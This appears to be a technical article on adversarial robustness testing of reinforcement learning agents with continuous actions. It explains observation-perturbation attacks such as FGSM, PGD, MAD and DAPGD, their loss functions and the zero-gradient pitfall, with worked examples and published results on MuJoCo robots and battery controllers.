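# Adversarial robustness testing of reinforcement learning agents with continuous action spaces

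## The agent, the attacker and the problem of continuous actions

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward after each action, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent's neural network to increase the total reward. Many agents pick from a short list of actions, such as the buttons of a game controller. Others have a continuous action space, which means they output real numbers, such as the torque on a robot's knee, the angle of a steering wheel or the charging rate of a battery.

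Adversarial robustness testing measures how much performance an agent loses when a tester deliberately disturbs it. The disturbance is usually a small, carefully computed error in the agent's observations. Researchers developed the methods for computing these errors on image classifiers, which pick one label from a list, so the methods must be adapted for agents that output continuous values such as torques.

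### The agent and its actions

The state $s_t$ is the full condition of the environment at time step $t$. The agent receives an observation of that state, which is a vector of numbers or an image, and outputs an action $a_t$. The environment then produces a reward $r_t$ and moves to the next state $s_{t+1}$. In most simulated control tasks the observation holds everything the agent needs, so formulas use $s$ for both the state and the observation unless an attacker makes them differ.

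The policy, written $\pi$, is the network that maps an observation to an action, or to a probability distribution over actions. Its quality shows in the return, the sum of rewards from a given step to the end of the episode. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, discount later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$R_t=\sum_{i=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,i-t}\,r_i$$

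Two functions predict the return. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the agent follows $\pi$. The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. The Bellman equation ties them together, with $s'$ for the next state:

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,r+\gamma V^\pi(s')\,\big]$$

Training algorithms estimate these functions to find good actions, but an attacker can use the same estimates to find bad ones, since $Q$ gives the expected reward over the rest of the episode for each action the agent could take now.

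When an agent has only a few possible actions, a network that estimates $Q$ is enough to define a policy, because the agent can compute $Q$ for every action and take the one with the highest value. The deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play Atari video games from the screen, works this way. Torques vary continuously, so they can't all be listed. Lillicrap and colleagues pointed out that even a coarse grid is large, since an arm with seven joints and three settings per joint has $3^7=2{,}187$ combinations, and that a grid discards the fact that neighbouring torques have similar effects. Continuous agents therefore usually have a separate network, the actor, that outputs the action directly. A second network, the critic, estimates $Q$ or $V$ during training.

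Actors come in two common forms. A deterministic actor outputs one vector, $a=\mu(s)$. A Gaussian actor outputs a mean $\mu(s)$ for each component of the action, and the agent samples the action around that mean with standard deviation $\sigma$. In some agents $\sigma$ also depends on the observation, but in the others a disturbed observation can shift only the mean.

A Gaussian draw can be arbitrarily large, and a motor's torque cannot. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, therefore pass the draw $u$ through the hyperbolic tangent, $a=\tanh(u)$, which squeezes any real number into the range from −1 to 1. Software can then rescale the result to the limits of the machine. *D2 Actor Critic* (2025) describes this squashed Gaussian as the most common action distribution in continuous control. Squashing changes the probability density, so the log-probability of an action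 needs a correction:

$$\log\pi(a\mid s)=\log\mathcal{N}\big(u;\mu(s),\sigma^2(s)\big)-\sum_i\log\big(1-\tanh^2(u_i)\big)$$

The term $1-\tanh^2(u_i)$ is the slope of the tanh curve, which is 1 at $u_i=0$ and about 0.01 at $u_i=3$. This slope is also a factor in the gradient of the action with respect to the observation, so an attacker has almost no gradient to follow when the agent already drives a motor close to its limit.

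Three training algorithms recur in this literature:

- DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), from Lillicrap and colleagues, trains a deterministic actor to output the action that its critic rates highest.
- PPO (proximal policy optimization), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, trains a Gaussian policy and removes the incentive for large changes in any single update.
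- SAC (soft actor-critic), from Haarnoja and colleagues, trains a squashed Gaussian and rewards randomness as well as return.

When Haarnoja and colleagues compared the three, they turned off exploration noise for evaluation and used SAC's mean action. So an agent under test may be a deterministic function from observation to action, even if it acted randomly during training.

Most tests run on simulated robots in MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact), a physics engine that Google DeepMind acquired in 2021 and open-sourced in 2022, according to Google DeepMind's *Overview*. A useful example is the Hopper, a flat, one-legged figure with a torso, thigh, leg and foot that has to hop forward. The Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page lists 11 numbers as input, 3 torques between −1 and 1 as output, and a limit of 1,000 steps per episode. Walker2d and HalfCheetah take 6 torques, Ant takes 8 and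 Humanoid takes 17. The current Humanoid has 348 observation numbers, according to the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* page, but some well-known attack results come from an older version with 376.

### Adversarial examples on a classifier

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed models' vulnerability to the way small changes add up across many inputs. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each label and picks the label with the highest logit. Suppose one logit is a weighted sum of the inputs, $w^\top x$, and an attacker adds a perturbation $\eta$ with no component larger than $\epsilon$ in absolute value. The logit changes by $w^\top\eta$. This change is largest when every component of $\eta$ has size $\epsilon$ and the same sign as its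 weight, and it then equals $\epsilon mn$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average absolute weight. An image has thousands of inputs, so changes too small to see can together change the logit by a large amount.

Real networks are not linear, but a gradient gives the best linear approximation around a given input. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses exactly that:

$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

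Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $y$ for the correct label, and $J$ for the training loss, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The attack needs only one gradient computation. With $\epsilon=0.25$ on handwritten digits whose pixels run from 0 to 1, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate of a shallow classifier to 99.9%.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps instead of one. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) gave it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, each step is

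$$x^{k+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{k}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{k},y)\big)\Big)$$

where $L$ is again the loss, $\alpha$ is the step size, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed perturbations, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any point that has left the allowed region back to its edge. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack that relies on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence comes from classification losses on two image collections, and it gives no assurance about a return that builds up over 1,000 steps.

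Both methods are white-box attacks because they need the network's weights and gradients. As written, they are also untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts as a success. A targeted attack instead lowers the loss for a label the attacker has chosen.

The size limit depends on how one measures a perturbation. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change in any component, so every component may change by up to $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget. The ℓ2 norm is the perturbation's straight-line length, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. To compare the norms fairly, *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) gave the ℓ2 attacker a budget of $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$ and the ℓ1 attacker a budget of $\epsilon d$ for an input with $d$ components. For the Hopper, whose input has 11 components, $\epsilon=0.075$ becomes an ℓ2 budget of about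 0.25 and an ℓ1 budget of about 0.83, all of which the ℓ1 attacker may apply to a single joint's reading.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to pose the attacker's task. One is to find the smallest perturbation that changes the model's output at all. The other is to fix the perturbation budget and find the perturbation that changes the output most, by some chosen measure. Both make sense for a classifier.

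### The attacker between the sensor and the agent

Test-time attacks leave the weights of the victim (the trained agent under test) fixed and change only what happens while it runs. Tampering with training, for example to plant a backdoor, is a separate subject.

The standard formal setting comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. They start from the Markov decision process, the usual mathematical version of the loop above, with states, actions, a reward function $R$, transition probabilities $p$ and a discount factor. To this they add an adversary $\nu$ and, for each state, a set $B(s)$ of observations that the adversary may substitute. The result is the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), in which each step runs as follows:

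$$\nu(s)\in B(s),\qquad a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\nu(s)),\qquad s'\sim p(\cdot\mid s,a),\qquad r=R(s,a,s')$$

The victim receives $\nu(s)$, but the next state and the reward depend on the true $s$. For example, a car with a slightly wrong GPS reading steers by that reading, but whether it hits a wall depends on its true position. In experiments on MuJoCo robots, Zhang and colleagues normalised the observations and then let $B(s)$ be an ℓ∞ ball of radius $\epsilon$ around the true observation.

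Two older frameworks seem similar but do not model an adversary who corrupts observations. A partially observable Markov decision process also has imperfect observations, but their errors follow fixed probabilities, whereas an adversary picks the worst error available. A robust Markov decision process does assume a worst case, but in the transition probabilities, which suits changes in a robot's mass or limb length. An attacker who disturbs actions or forces poses yet another problem.

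For a fixed victim, the SA-MDP has a well-defined worst attacker. Write $\tilde V$ for the victim's value under that attacker. It satisfies a Bellman equation with a minimum in it:

$$\tilde V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\;\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\tilde V(s')\big]$$

Zhang and colleagues proved that repeatedly applying the right-hand side converges to the true $\tilde V$. Their proof assumes an adversary that looks only at the current state and follows the same rule throughout. The equation is also written for finite sets of states and actions, but a robot with real-valued joints has continuous states and actions. Practical attacks therefore approximate the minimum. A victim's return under any one of these attacks is an optimistic estimate of its worst case, since a better attack may exist.

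A policy that is optimal without an attacker can earn nothing under attack. In a three-state example from the same paper, the adversary always shows the victim the wrong state, so the optimal policy picks the wrong action everywhere, while a policy that acts at random still collects some reward. The effect was less extreme but still large for a PPO-trained Hopper, which averaged a return of about 3,168 over 50 episodes without an attack. Random noise within $\epsilon=0.075$ only reduced the return to 2,915, so testing with noise alone would have made the agent look safe, but the strongest attack at the same budget reduced it to 734.

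### From game buttons to torques

The first attacks of this kind targeted agents with discrete actions. Schott and colleagues credit Behzadan and Munir with showing in 2017 that DQN agents were vulnerable. Shortly afterwards, Huang and colleagues published a broader study, which later work usually starts from. They trained agents on four Atari games with DQN and two other algorithms, then applied FGSM to the screen images at every step.

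FGSM needs a correct label, which a game does not provide. Huang and colleagues assumed that a well-trained agent plays well and used its preferred action as the label. DQN's policy puts all the weight on one action, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. To compute the attack, they converted DQN's Q-values into probabilities, without changing how the agent played. In many cases, a perturbation budget of 0.001, on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, cut the average score by half or more. A change that small is lost when the image is stored in 8-bit form again. Perturbations computed on a separately trained agent also worked, though less well.

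Work on continuous control followed, mostly as a by-product of attempts to train more robust agents. According to Zhang and colleagues, Mandlekar and colleagues trained agents on a few simple tasks with a weak FGSM-style attack, and Pattanaik and colleagues used stronger attacks with several gradient steps. Pattanaik's group mainly measured robustness to changes in the environment, so their results provide little information about how agents handle perturbed observations.

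### What goes missing with continuous actions

Huang and colleagues could reuse a classifier attack almost unchanged because a game-playing agent chooses from a short list of buttons, much as a classifier chooses from a list of labels. An agent that outputs torques lacks three things the attack relies on, and the first is a correct label. The victim's clean action can stand in for the right answer, as it did on Atari, but it is one of infinitely many possible actions, so there is no list entry whose probability the usual classification loss could lower. The attacker has to choose how to measure the distance between actions instead. Defenders had the same problem. Zhang and colleagues point out that one family of certified defences treats a DQN's actions as labels, and that nobody had a clear way to extend it to continuous actions.

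Continuous actions also have no decision boundary. A perturbation either changes a DQN's top action or doesn't, so the attacker knows at once whether it worked. But almost any perturbation, however small, shifts a torque slightly. The first of the two ways to pose the attacker's task is to find the smallest perturbation that changes the output, which is useless here because that perturbation is practically zero. Only the version with a fixed budget still works, and it requires defining how much change in which torque counts as damage.

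Finally, the success of an attack depends on the whole episode. An attack on a classifier can be judged by the label given to one image, but a Hopper agent outputs three torques at each of up to 1,000 steps, and the attack succeeds to the extent that it lowers the return. The agent might recover from a badly wrong torque in mid-air yet fall over after a slight error on landing. The size of the change in the action at a single step therefore does not show whether the agent will fall.

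## Replacing the classifier's loss with a distance between actions

A gradient attack needs a number to increase. On a classifier, that number is the loss for the correct label. On an agent that outputs torques, the attacker can instead use the distance between two actions: the one the victim takes on the clean observation $s$ and the one it takes on the disturbed observation $\tilde s$:

$$\max_{\tilde s\in B(s)} D\big(\pi(\tilde s),\,\pi(s)\big)$$

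$D$ replaces the classification loss, and the rest of PGD stays the same. As on Atari, using the clean action as the reference assumes that the victim acts well when undisturbed, because pushing the victim away from a bad action might improve its performance.

### Squared, absolute and Huber error

Let $d_i$ be the change in component $i$ of the action. Three regression losses are common:

- Squared error, $\sum_i d_i^2$.
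- Absolute error, $\sum_i |d_i|$.
- Huber loss, which for each component is $\tfrac12 d_i^2$ up to a threshold $\kappa$ and $\kappa(|d_i|-\tfrac12\kappa)$ beyond it, so it is quadratic for small changes and linear for large ones.

If the action has only one component, the choice of loss hardly matters. All three losses grow with $|d|$, so the same $\tilde s$ maximises all of them. Their gradients differ in length, but PGD with an ℓ∞ budget uses only the signs of the gradient's components.

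When an action has several components, the losses can rank the same attacks differently. Suppose the attacker can shift one torque by 0.4, or two torques by 0.25 each. Squared error is larger for the single shift (0.16 against 0.125), while absolute error is larger for the two smaller ones (0.5 against 0.4). Huber loss gives the same ranking as squared error if $\kappa=1$ and as absolute error if $\kappa=0.1$. Which shift does more harm depends on the robot, which none of these formulas takes into account. The losses also depend on the units of each component, so if one is a steering angle in radians and another is a speed in metres per second, the tester should first rescale both to the same range.

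Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah (2024), in *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, wrote a version of PGD that accepts any of these losses. They attacked a SAC agent that charges and discharges a building's battery in CityLearn, an energy simulator that uses recorded data. With $\epsilon=0.05$ and 100 iterations, the attack reversed the agent's decision to charge or discharge in 27% of time steps, and the building used 2% more electricity than with no controller. Without an attack, a PPO agent that performed about as well as the SAC agent used 12% less than with no controller. The researchers reported the mean absolute change in the action instead of a success rate.

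### The divergence between two Gaussian policies

A Gaussian actor outputs a probability distribution, so the attacker can compare whole distributions. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It takes actions drawn from the clean policy and averages the difference between their log-probabilities under the clean and the disturbed policy:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)-\log\pi(a\mid\tilde s)\big]$$

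Assume that both Gaussians have the same diagonal covariance, meaning that the components vary independently and component $i$ has standard deviation $\sigma_i$ in both. The normalising constants of the two densities are then equal and cancel, which leaves

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i\frac{(a_i-\mu_i(\tilde s))^2-(a_i-\mu_i(s))^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right]$$

Under the clean policy, $a_i$ varies around $\mu_i(s)$ with variance $\sigma_i^2$. The second square therefore averages $\sigma_i^2$, and the first averages $\sigma_i^2+(\mu_i(\tilde s)-\mu_i(s))^2$. Subtracting one from the other gives

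$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\frac12\sum_i\frac{\big(\mu_i(\tilde s)-\mu_i(s)\big)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

This is squared error with each component divided by its variance, so a shift of 0.1 in a torque with $\sigma=0.1$ counts 25 times as much as the same shift in a torque with $\sigma=0.5$. The weighting is questionable because $\sigma$ comes from training, where it controls exploration, and a joint with a small $\sigma$ isn't necessarily the one that keeps the robot upright.

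For SAC's squashed Gaussian, the KL divergence can also be misleading. It has the same value before and after the tanh, because applying the same invertible function to both distributions doesn't change it. For equal $\sigma$, moving the mean from 3 to 4 before the tanh therefore gives the same KL divergence as moving it from 0 to 1, even though the first move changes the final torque by 0.004 and the second by 0.76. If the tester runs SAC on its mean action, squared error on $\tanh(\mu)$ is a better loss, since it measures the change in the torque the motor receives.

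### The maximal action difference attack

Zhang and colleagues introduced the best-known attack of this type, the maximal action difference (MAD) attack. At every time step of the episode, the attacker does the following:

1. Record the victim's clean action distribution at $s$, and set $\tilde s=s$.
2. Compute the gradient of the KL divergence with respect to $\tilde s$, and add Gaussian noise to it.
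3. For an ℓ∞ budget, take the sign of each component and move $\tilde s$ by a step $\eta$ in that direction.
4. Clip $\tilde s$ to the allowed range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then give $\tilde s$ to the victim.

Their PPO agents have a $\sigma$ that doesn't depend on the observation, so the divergence reduces to the weighted squared error above. DDPG has no $\sigma$, so they set it to 1 for every component, which gives unweighted squared error.

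The attack is based on a theorem by Zhang and colleagues, who proved that the value a victim loses to the worst attacker is at most a constant times the largest total variation distance between its clean and disturbed action distributions. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, and is at most $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$. If the KL divergence is tiny everywhere, the agent therefore cannot lose much value, so it makes sense to look for places where the divergence is large.

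But the theorem doesn't imply that a large divergence reduces the agent's return. The bound is also very loose. Its constant is $2\big[1+\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2\big]$ times the largest reward, or about 19,800 times that reward for $\gamma=0.99$, whereas two discounted returns can differ by at most 200 times the largest reward. The bound is therefore informative only when the total variation distance is below about 0.01.

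In practice, the results varied by robot. The table gives the average returns that Zhang and colleagues measured for ordinary PPO agents over 50 episodes:

| Robot | ε | Clean | Random noise | MAD | Strongest of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,505 | 734 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,469 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 0.075 | 5,271 | 5,648 | 1,140 | 884 |

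MAD severely harmed the agent's performance on Humanoid, where random noise did no harm. On Walker2d, MAD was no more effective than noise, even though an attack guided by an estimate of future reward showed that the agent was fragile.

MAD is also a poor test of agents trained against the same loss. Zhang and colleagues trained some PPO agents with a penalty on this divergence. One of these agents, trained on Hopper, had a return of 3,704 without an attack and 3,443 under MAD, but the reward-guided attack cut it to 1,236. Researchers still use MAD as a baseline. For example, *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares a new attack with MAD on a PPO agent in a simulated highway task.

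### Why the gradient is zero at the clean observation

MAD adds noise to the gradient because the attack could not start without it. The gradient of the squared error is

$$\nabla_{\tilde s}\,\|\pi(\tilde s)-\pi(s)\|^2=2\,J(\tilde s)^\top\big(\pi(\tilde s)-\pi(s)\big)$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of each action component with respect to each observation component. At $\tilde s=s$ the bracket is zero, so the gradient is exactly zero for any network. The same holds for the KL divergence, which is zero at $\tilde s=s$ and never negative. The clean observation is therefore a minimum, where a smooth function is flat. Absolute error has a kink at that point, but PyTorch, a common neural network library, returns a slope of zero there.

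Classifier attacks rarely have this problem. If a classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the loss compares this with 1, and the difference of 0.1 produces a gradient. When the loss compares an agent's clean action with itself, there is no difference to produce a gradient.

When the gradient is zero at the clean observation, FGSM returns that observation unchanged. PGD started from the same point doesn't move either, because every iteration computes the same zero gradient. The software reports no error and the victim keeps its clean return, so a fragile agent appears perfectly robust.

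Some published pseudocode contains this flaw. Broda-Milian and colleagues' PGD algorithm starts from a perturbation of zero and compares the output with the network's own prediction, so with squared error the perturbation would never change. In *CIVA*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give a version of MAD that also starts from zero and adds no noise. Both groups report attacks that changed the victim's actions, so their code presumably differed from the pseudocode. Rounding errors may also have helped, since a sign step turns even a difference of $10^{-8}$ into a full-sized step.

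### Three remedies

The simplest remedy is a random start. The attacker first moves $\tilde s$ to a random point within the budget, where the gradient is no longer zero, and then runs PGD as usual. In *ACADIA* (2022), Ali, Al Ameedi and colleagues instead moved every component by a fixed amount in a random direction. They then added momentum, which carries part of each gradient over to the next iteration, and reported that momentum helped especially in targeted attacks and continuous environments.

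MAD uses stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds fresh noise at every iteration:

$$\tilde s^{\,k+1}=\Pi_{B(s)}\Big(\tilde s^{\,k}+\eta\,\nabla D(\tilde s^{\,k})+\sqrt{2\eta/\beta}\;\xi\Big)$$

Here $\xi$ is a vector of standard Gaussian noise, and a larger $\beta$ means less noise. On the first iteration the gradient is zero, so noise alone determines the direction. In later iterations, noise can also carry $\tilde s$ out of a shallow local maximum. The ℓ∞ version uses a sign step, so its first iteration moves every component by $\eta$ in a random direction, as Ali and colleagues' start does. Zhang and colleagues found ten iterations sufficient when they used SGLD in training. They also warned that the result can be far below the true maximum.

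Anyone who copies the method should check both the update formula and the code. Zhang and colleagues print the general update with a minus sign before the gradient, although they want to maximise. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) reports that the original code also implemented SGLD incorrectly and that later projects inherited the error.

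Power iteration uses curvature instead of slope. Near the clean observation, a smooth distance is approximately $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$, where $\delta=\tilde s-s$ and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives at $s$. Among perturbations of the same ℓ2 length, those along the eigenvector of $H$ with the largest eigenvalue maximize this approximation. To find that direction, the attacker starts with a random vector $v$ and repeatedly replaces it with $Hv$, rescaled to length 1.

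Forming $H$ would take a lot of computation, but the attacker doesn't need it. Since the gradient at $s$ is zero, $Hv$ is approximately $\nabla D(s+hv)/h$ for a small $h$, so each iteration takes only one extra gradient. Virtual adversarial training, a method for smoothing classifiers, finds its perturbations this way. For an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker can take the signs of the resulting vector, although that doesn't guarantee the best corner of the allowed box. The quadratic approximation has the same value for $\delta$ and $-\delta$, so the attacker has to try both.

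### A policy small enough to check by hand

For example, an agent with two observation components and one action might follow the policy $\pi(s)=\tanh(2s_1-3s_2)$. At $s=(0.2,-0.1)$, the value inside the tanh is $0.4+0.3=0.7$, so the clean action is $\tanh(0.7)=0.604$.

With an ℓ∞ budget of $\epsilon=0.05$, the attacker can change the value inside the tanh by at most $(2+3)\times0.05=0.25$ in either direction. The two extreme attacks are:

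| Disturbed observation | Value inside the tanh | Action | Change from clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.25, −0.15) | 0.95 | 0.740 | +0.135 |
| (0.15, −0.05) | 0.45 | 0.422 | −0.182 |

The tanh makes the two changes unequal. Its slope at 0.7 is 0.635, so a linear estimate gives a change of 0.159 in either direction. But the curve flattens as the action approaches 1, so the upward push changes the action by less than 0.159 and the downward push by more.

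The squared-error gradient at $\tilde s$ is

$$2\big(\pi(\tilde s)-0.604\big)\big(1-\pi(\tilde s)^2\big)\,(2,-3)$$

The gradient's sign depends only on whether the disturbed action is above or below the clean action, 0.604. If the random start raises the action, every PGD step raises it further, and the attack ends at 0.740. If the start lowers the action, the attack ends at 0.422, which is a larger change. More iterations don't help an attack that started upward, because to reach 0.422 it would have to pass back through the clean action, where the loss is zero.

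A uniformly random start is equally likely to fall on either side, so a single run finds the weaker attack half the time. The attacker should restart several times and keep the result with the largest distance. The chance that all $n$ runs miss the stronger attack is $2^{-n}$, or about 3% for five runs. Power iteration finds the direction $(2,-3)$ in one iteration here, and trying both signs gives both rows of the table. If the agent were a squashed Gaussian with constant $\sigma$, the KL divergence would be the same for both attacks, because the value inside the tanh moves by 0.25 in each, so it could not be used to choose between them.

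If the agent is instead at $s=(0.9,-0.4)$, the value inside the tanh is 3 and the action is 0.995. The same budget can lower the action by only 0.003. Sign steps still work because they use only the sign of the gradient. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, $\tanh(u)$ rounds to exactly 1 once $u$ exceeds about 9, and the gradient becomes zero. The attacker can then differentiate the value inside the tanh instead. Even so, a small perturbation can barely change an action this close to its limit, so an attack may look weak simply because the agent often runs its motors at full power.

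### Aiming for a chosen action

Instead of pushing the action away from where it is, the attacker can pull it towards a target $\hat a$:

$$\tilde s=\arg\min_{\tilde s\in B(s)}\|\pi(\tilde s)-\hat a\|^2$$

Andam and colleagues give this formula for an attack in which a learned adversary picks the target and a single FGSM step perturbs the observation to bring the agent's action closer to it. The gradient at the clean observation is $2J(s)^\top(\pi(s)-\hat a)$, which is usually nonzero because the target differs from the clean action, so the attack needs no random start. In the example above, one FGSM step of size 0.05 gives 0.422 for a target of −1 and 0.740 for a target of +1.

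Trying both ends works well for one action component, but the number of extreme targets doubles with each added component. The Hopper's 3 torques have 8 extreme combinations, and the Humanoid's 17 torques have 131,072. The attacker therefore needs a way to choose among them. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a one-step attack that draws a random target near the clean action. This also avoids the zero gradient, but the target isn't chosen for the harm it causes. Choosing targets by their effect on future reward requires an estimate of that reward or a learned adversary.

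The budget may also be too small to reach the target. In the example, an attacker who wants the agent to output −1 can get the output no lower than 0.422. The tester should report the action the agent took, because reporting only the target would exaggerate the attack's effect.

### No natural stopping point

Minimum-norm attacks search for the smallest perturbation that succeeds and stop shrinking it at the decision boundary. Broda-Milian and colleagues rejected these attacks for agents with continuous actions because such agents have no decision boundary.

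For the tanh policy, an attacker must move each observation component by about 0.0003 to change the action by 0.001, and by about 0.029 to change it by 0.1. To say how robust the agent is, a tester must first decide how large a change in the action matters.

A tester could take that threshold from the task, for instance the steering error that would take a car out of its lane. The tester could also divide the actions into classes, such as charging and discharging, which creates a boundary at zero. With a fixed budget, the attacker doesn't need a threshold, and the attack ends after a set number of iterations.

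### Attacking the distribution instead of one sampled action

Some attacks on stochastic agents draw one action from the clean policy and one from the disturbed policy, then increase the squared error between them. Duan, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective* (2025) that this may change the policy as a whole very little, because the agent can still pick neighbouring actions that work almost as well, and in navigation there may be several good routes. The point about routes applies less to a Gaussian policy, which has only one peak.

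Sampling noise is a more concrete problem. If the action in the tanh example is the mean of a Gaussian with $\sigma=0.2$, the difference between two sampled actions has a standard deviation of 0.28 from chance alone, while the strongest attack moves the mean by only 0.18. Even at the best perturbation, about one gradient in four would point in the wrong direction. Sampling also produces a nonzero gradient at the clean observation, but in a random direction.

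Duan and colleagues' alternative is distribution-aware projected gradient descent (DAPGD). It maximises the Bhattacharyya distance, which measures how little two distributions overlap:

$$D_B=-\ln\int\sqrt{\pi(a\mid\tilde s)\,\pi(a\mid s)}\;da$$

The distance is zero for identical distributions and grows without limit as the overlap shrinks. DAPGD starts from the clean observation plus Gaussian noise scaled by 0.001, then takes 50 or 100 sign steps of size 2/255 within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. The printed algorithm adds the clipped perturbation to $\tilde s$ instead of $s$, which would let the total perturbation exceed the budget. This is probably a misprint.

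They tested it on simulated cars that choose a velocity and a steering angle in three Safety Gymnasium tasks: reaching a goal, driving in a circle and pressing buttons. They trained the agents with TRPO, a predecessor of PPO. The table shows the lowest average reward at either iteration count. The strongest of the seven other attacks was TPGD, which maximises a KL divergence in its original form for classifiers.

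| Task | No attack | PGD on sampled actions | TPGD | DAPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 26.04 | 22.96 | 20.34 | 19.97 |
| Circle | 42.14 | 40.89 | 33.75 | 33.35 |
| Button | 9.15 | 6.97 | 6.55 | 5.38 |

Duan and colleagues report that DAPGD reduced reward by an average of 18.67% more than the best rival attack. Most of that average comes from the Button task, where the drop was about 45% larger. The drop was 6.5% larger on Goal and 4.8% larger on Circle, and the difference on Goal was smaller than the spread between runs. Against agents retrained to resist PGD, the average advantage was 25.38%. On Goal and Circle, replacing PGD on sampled actions with either of the other two attacks produced the larger gain.

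It's unclear how much the Bhattacharyya distance itself contributes. For two Gaussians with the same fixed $\sigma$, it equals

$$D_B=\frac18\sum_i\frac{\big(\mu_i(\tilde s)-\mu_i(s)\big)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

which is exactly a quarter of the KL divergence. Multiplying a loss by a constant doesn't change the sign of its gradient, so from the same start both losses would produce the same attack. Yet Duan and colleagues found that the Bhattacharyya distance beat the KL divergence on the Button task at every iteration count. Either their agents' $\sigma$ varied with the observation, which the paper leaves open, or the difference was chance.

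If $\sigma$ varies, the two losses favour different perturbations. With the mean unchanged, halving $\sigma$ gives a KL divergence of 0.81 and doubling it gives 0.32, while the Bhattacharyya distance is 0.11 in both cases. Neither change would affect an agent that the tester runs on its mean action, so a loss that includes $\sigma$ can waste part of the budget on such an agent.

Wang and colleagues later compared MAD and DAPGD on DreamerV3, an agent that acts from images and keeps a memory of earlier ones. They used a budget of 24/255 and five episodes per attack. On a walking task with continuous actions, MAD lowered the reward from 952 to 935, and DAPGD lowered it to 773. MAD was the stronger attack on the video game Pong, which has discrete actions. It cut the score from 21 to 7, while DAPGD cut it only to 19.

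On the walking task, the two attacks changed the action distribution by almost the same amount, with average KL divergences of 0.753 for MAD and 0.775 for DAPGD, but DAPGD reduced the agent's reward by ten times as much. MAD is designed to maximise this divergence, yet it had the lowest of the six attacks tested. That suggests poor optimisation, possibly because the printed algorithm starts from zero. Recording the distance achieved as well as the return can help testers catch this kind of failure, but the distance is a poor predictor of how much reward the agent loses. The attack with the largest divergence on this task, 1.35, reduced the reward by 17%, while another with a divergence of 1.00 reduced it by 23%.

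## Turning a continuous action into two classes

In the CityLearn simulator, too, an attack can change an agent's actions without doing much harm. To address this, Broda-Milian and colleagues kept the classifier attack unchanged and modified the network it targets. They replaced the network's single output with two, so that a battery controller with a continuous action can be attacked as a classifier that chooses between charging and discharging.

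### Nearly every action changed, little harm done

The first agent controls a battery. Its action is the share of the battery's capacity to charge or discharge over the next hour, from −1 to 1, with this range divided into 20 steps. The agent, trained with PPO, reads 31 numbers, such as the temperature, the electricity price and the battery's charge. Its network outputs one logit per step, so a classifier attack can be applied to it directly. CityLearn divides each result by the figure for the same building without a controller, so a value below 1 is a saving.

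| Attack on the discrete PPO agent | Electricity use | Daily peaks | Hour-to-hour swings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1.09 |
| Auto-conjugate gradient, untargeted | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.27 |
| Brendel–Bethge, untargeted | 0.93 | 1.01 | 1.33 |
| Brendel–Bethge, aimed at the worst action | 3.27 | 2.93 | 17.46 |

Auto-conjugate gradient (ACG) refines PGD and works within a fixed budget. The Brendel–Bethge attack is a minimum-norm attack, which makes sense here because 20 separate actions have decision boundaries. The untargeted attacks changed about 99% of the agent's actions, but the building used less electricity than it would have without a controller.

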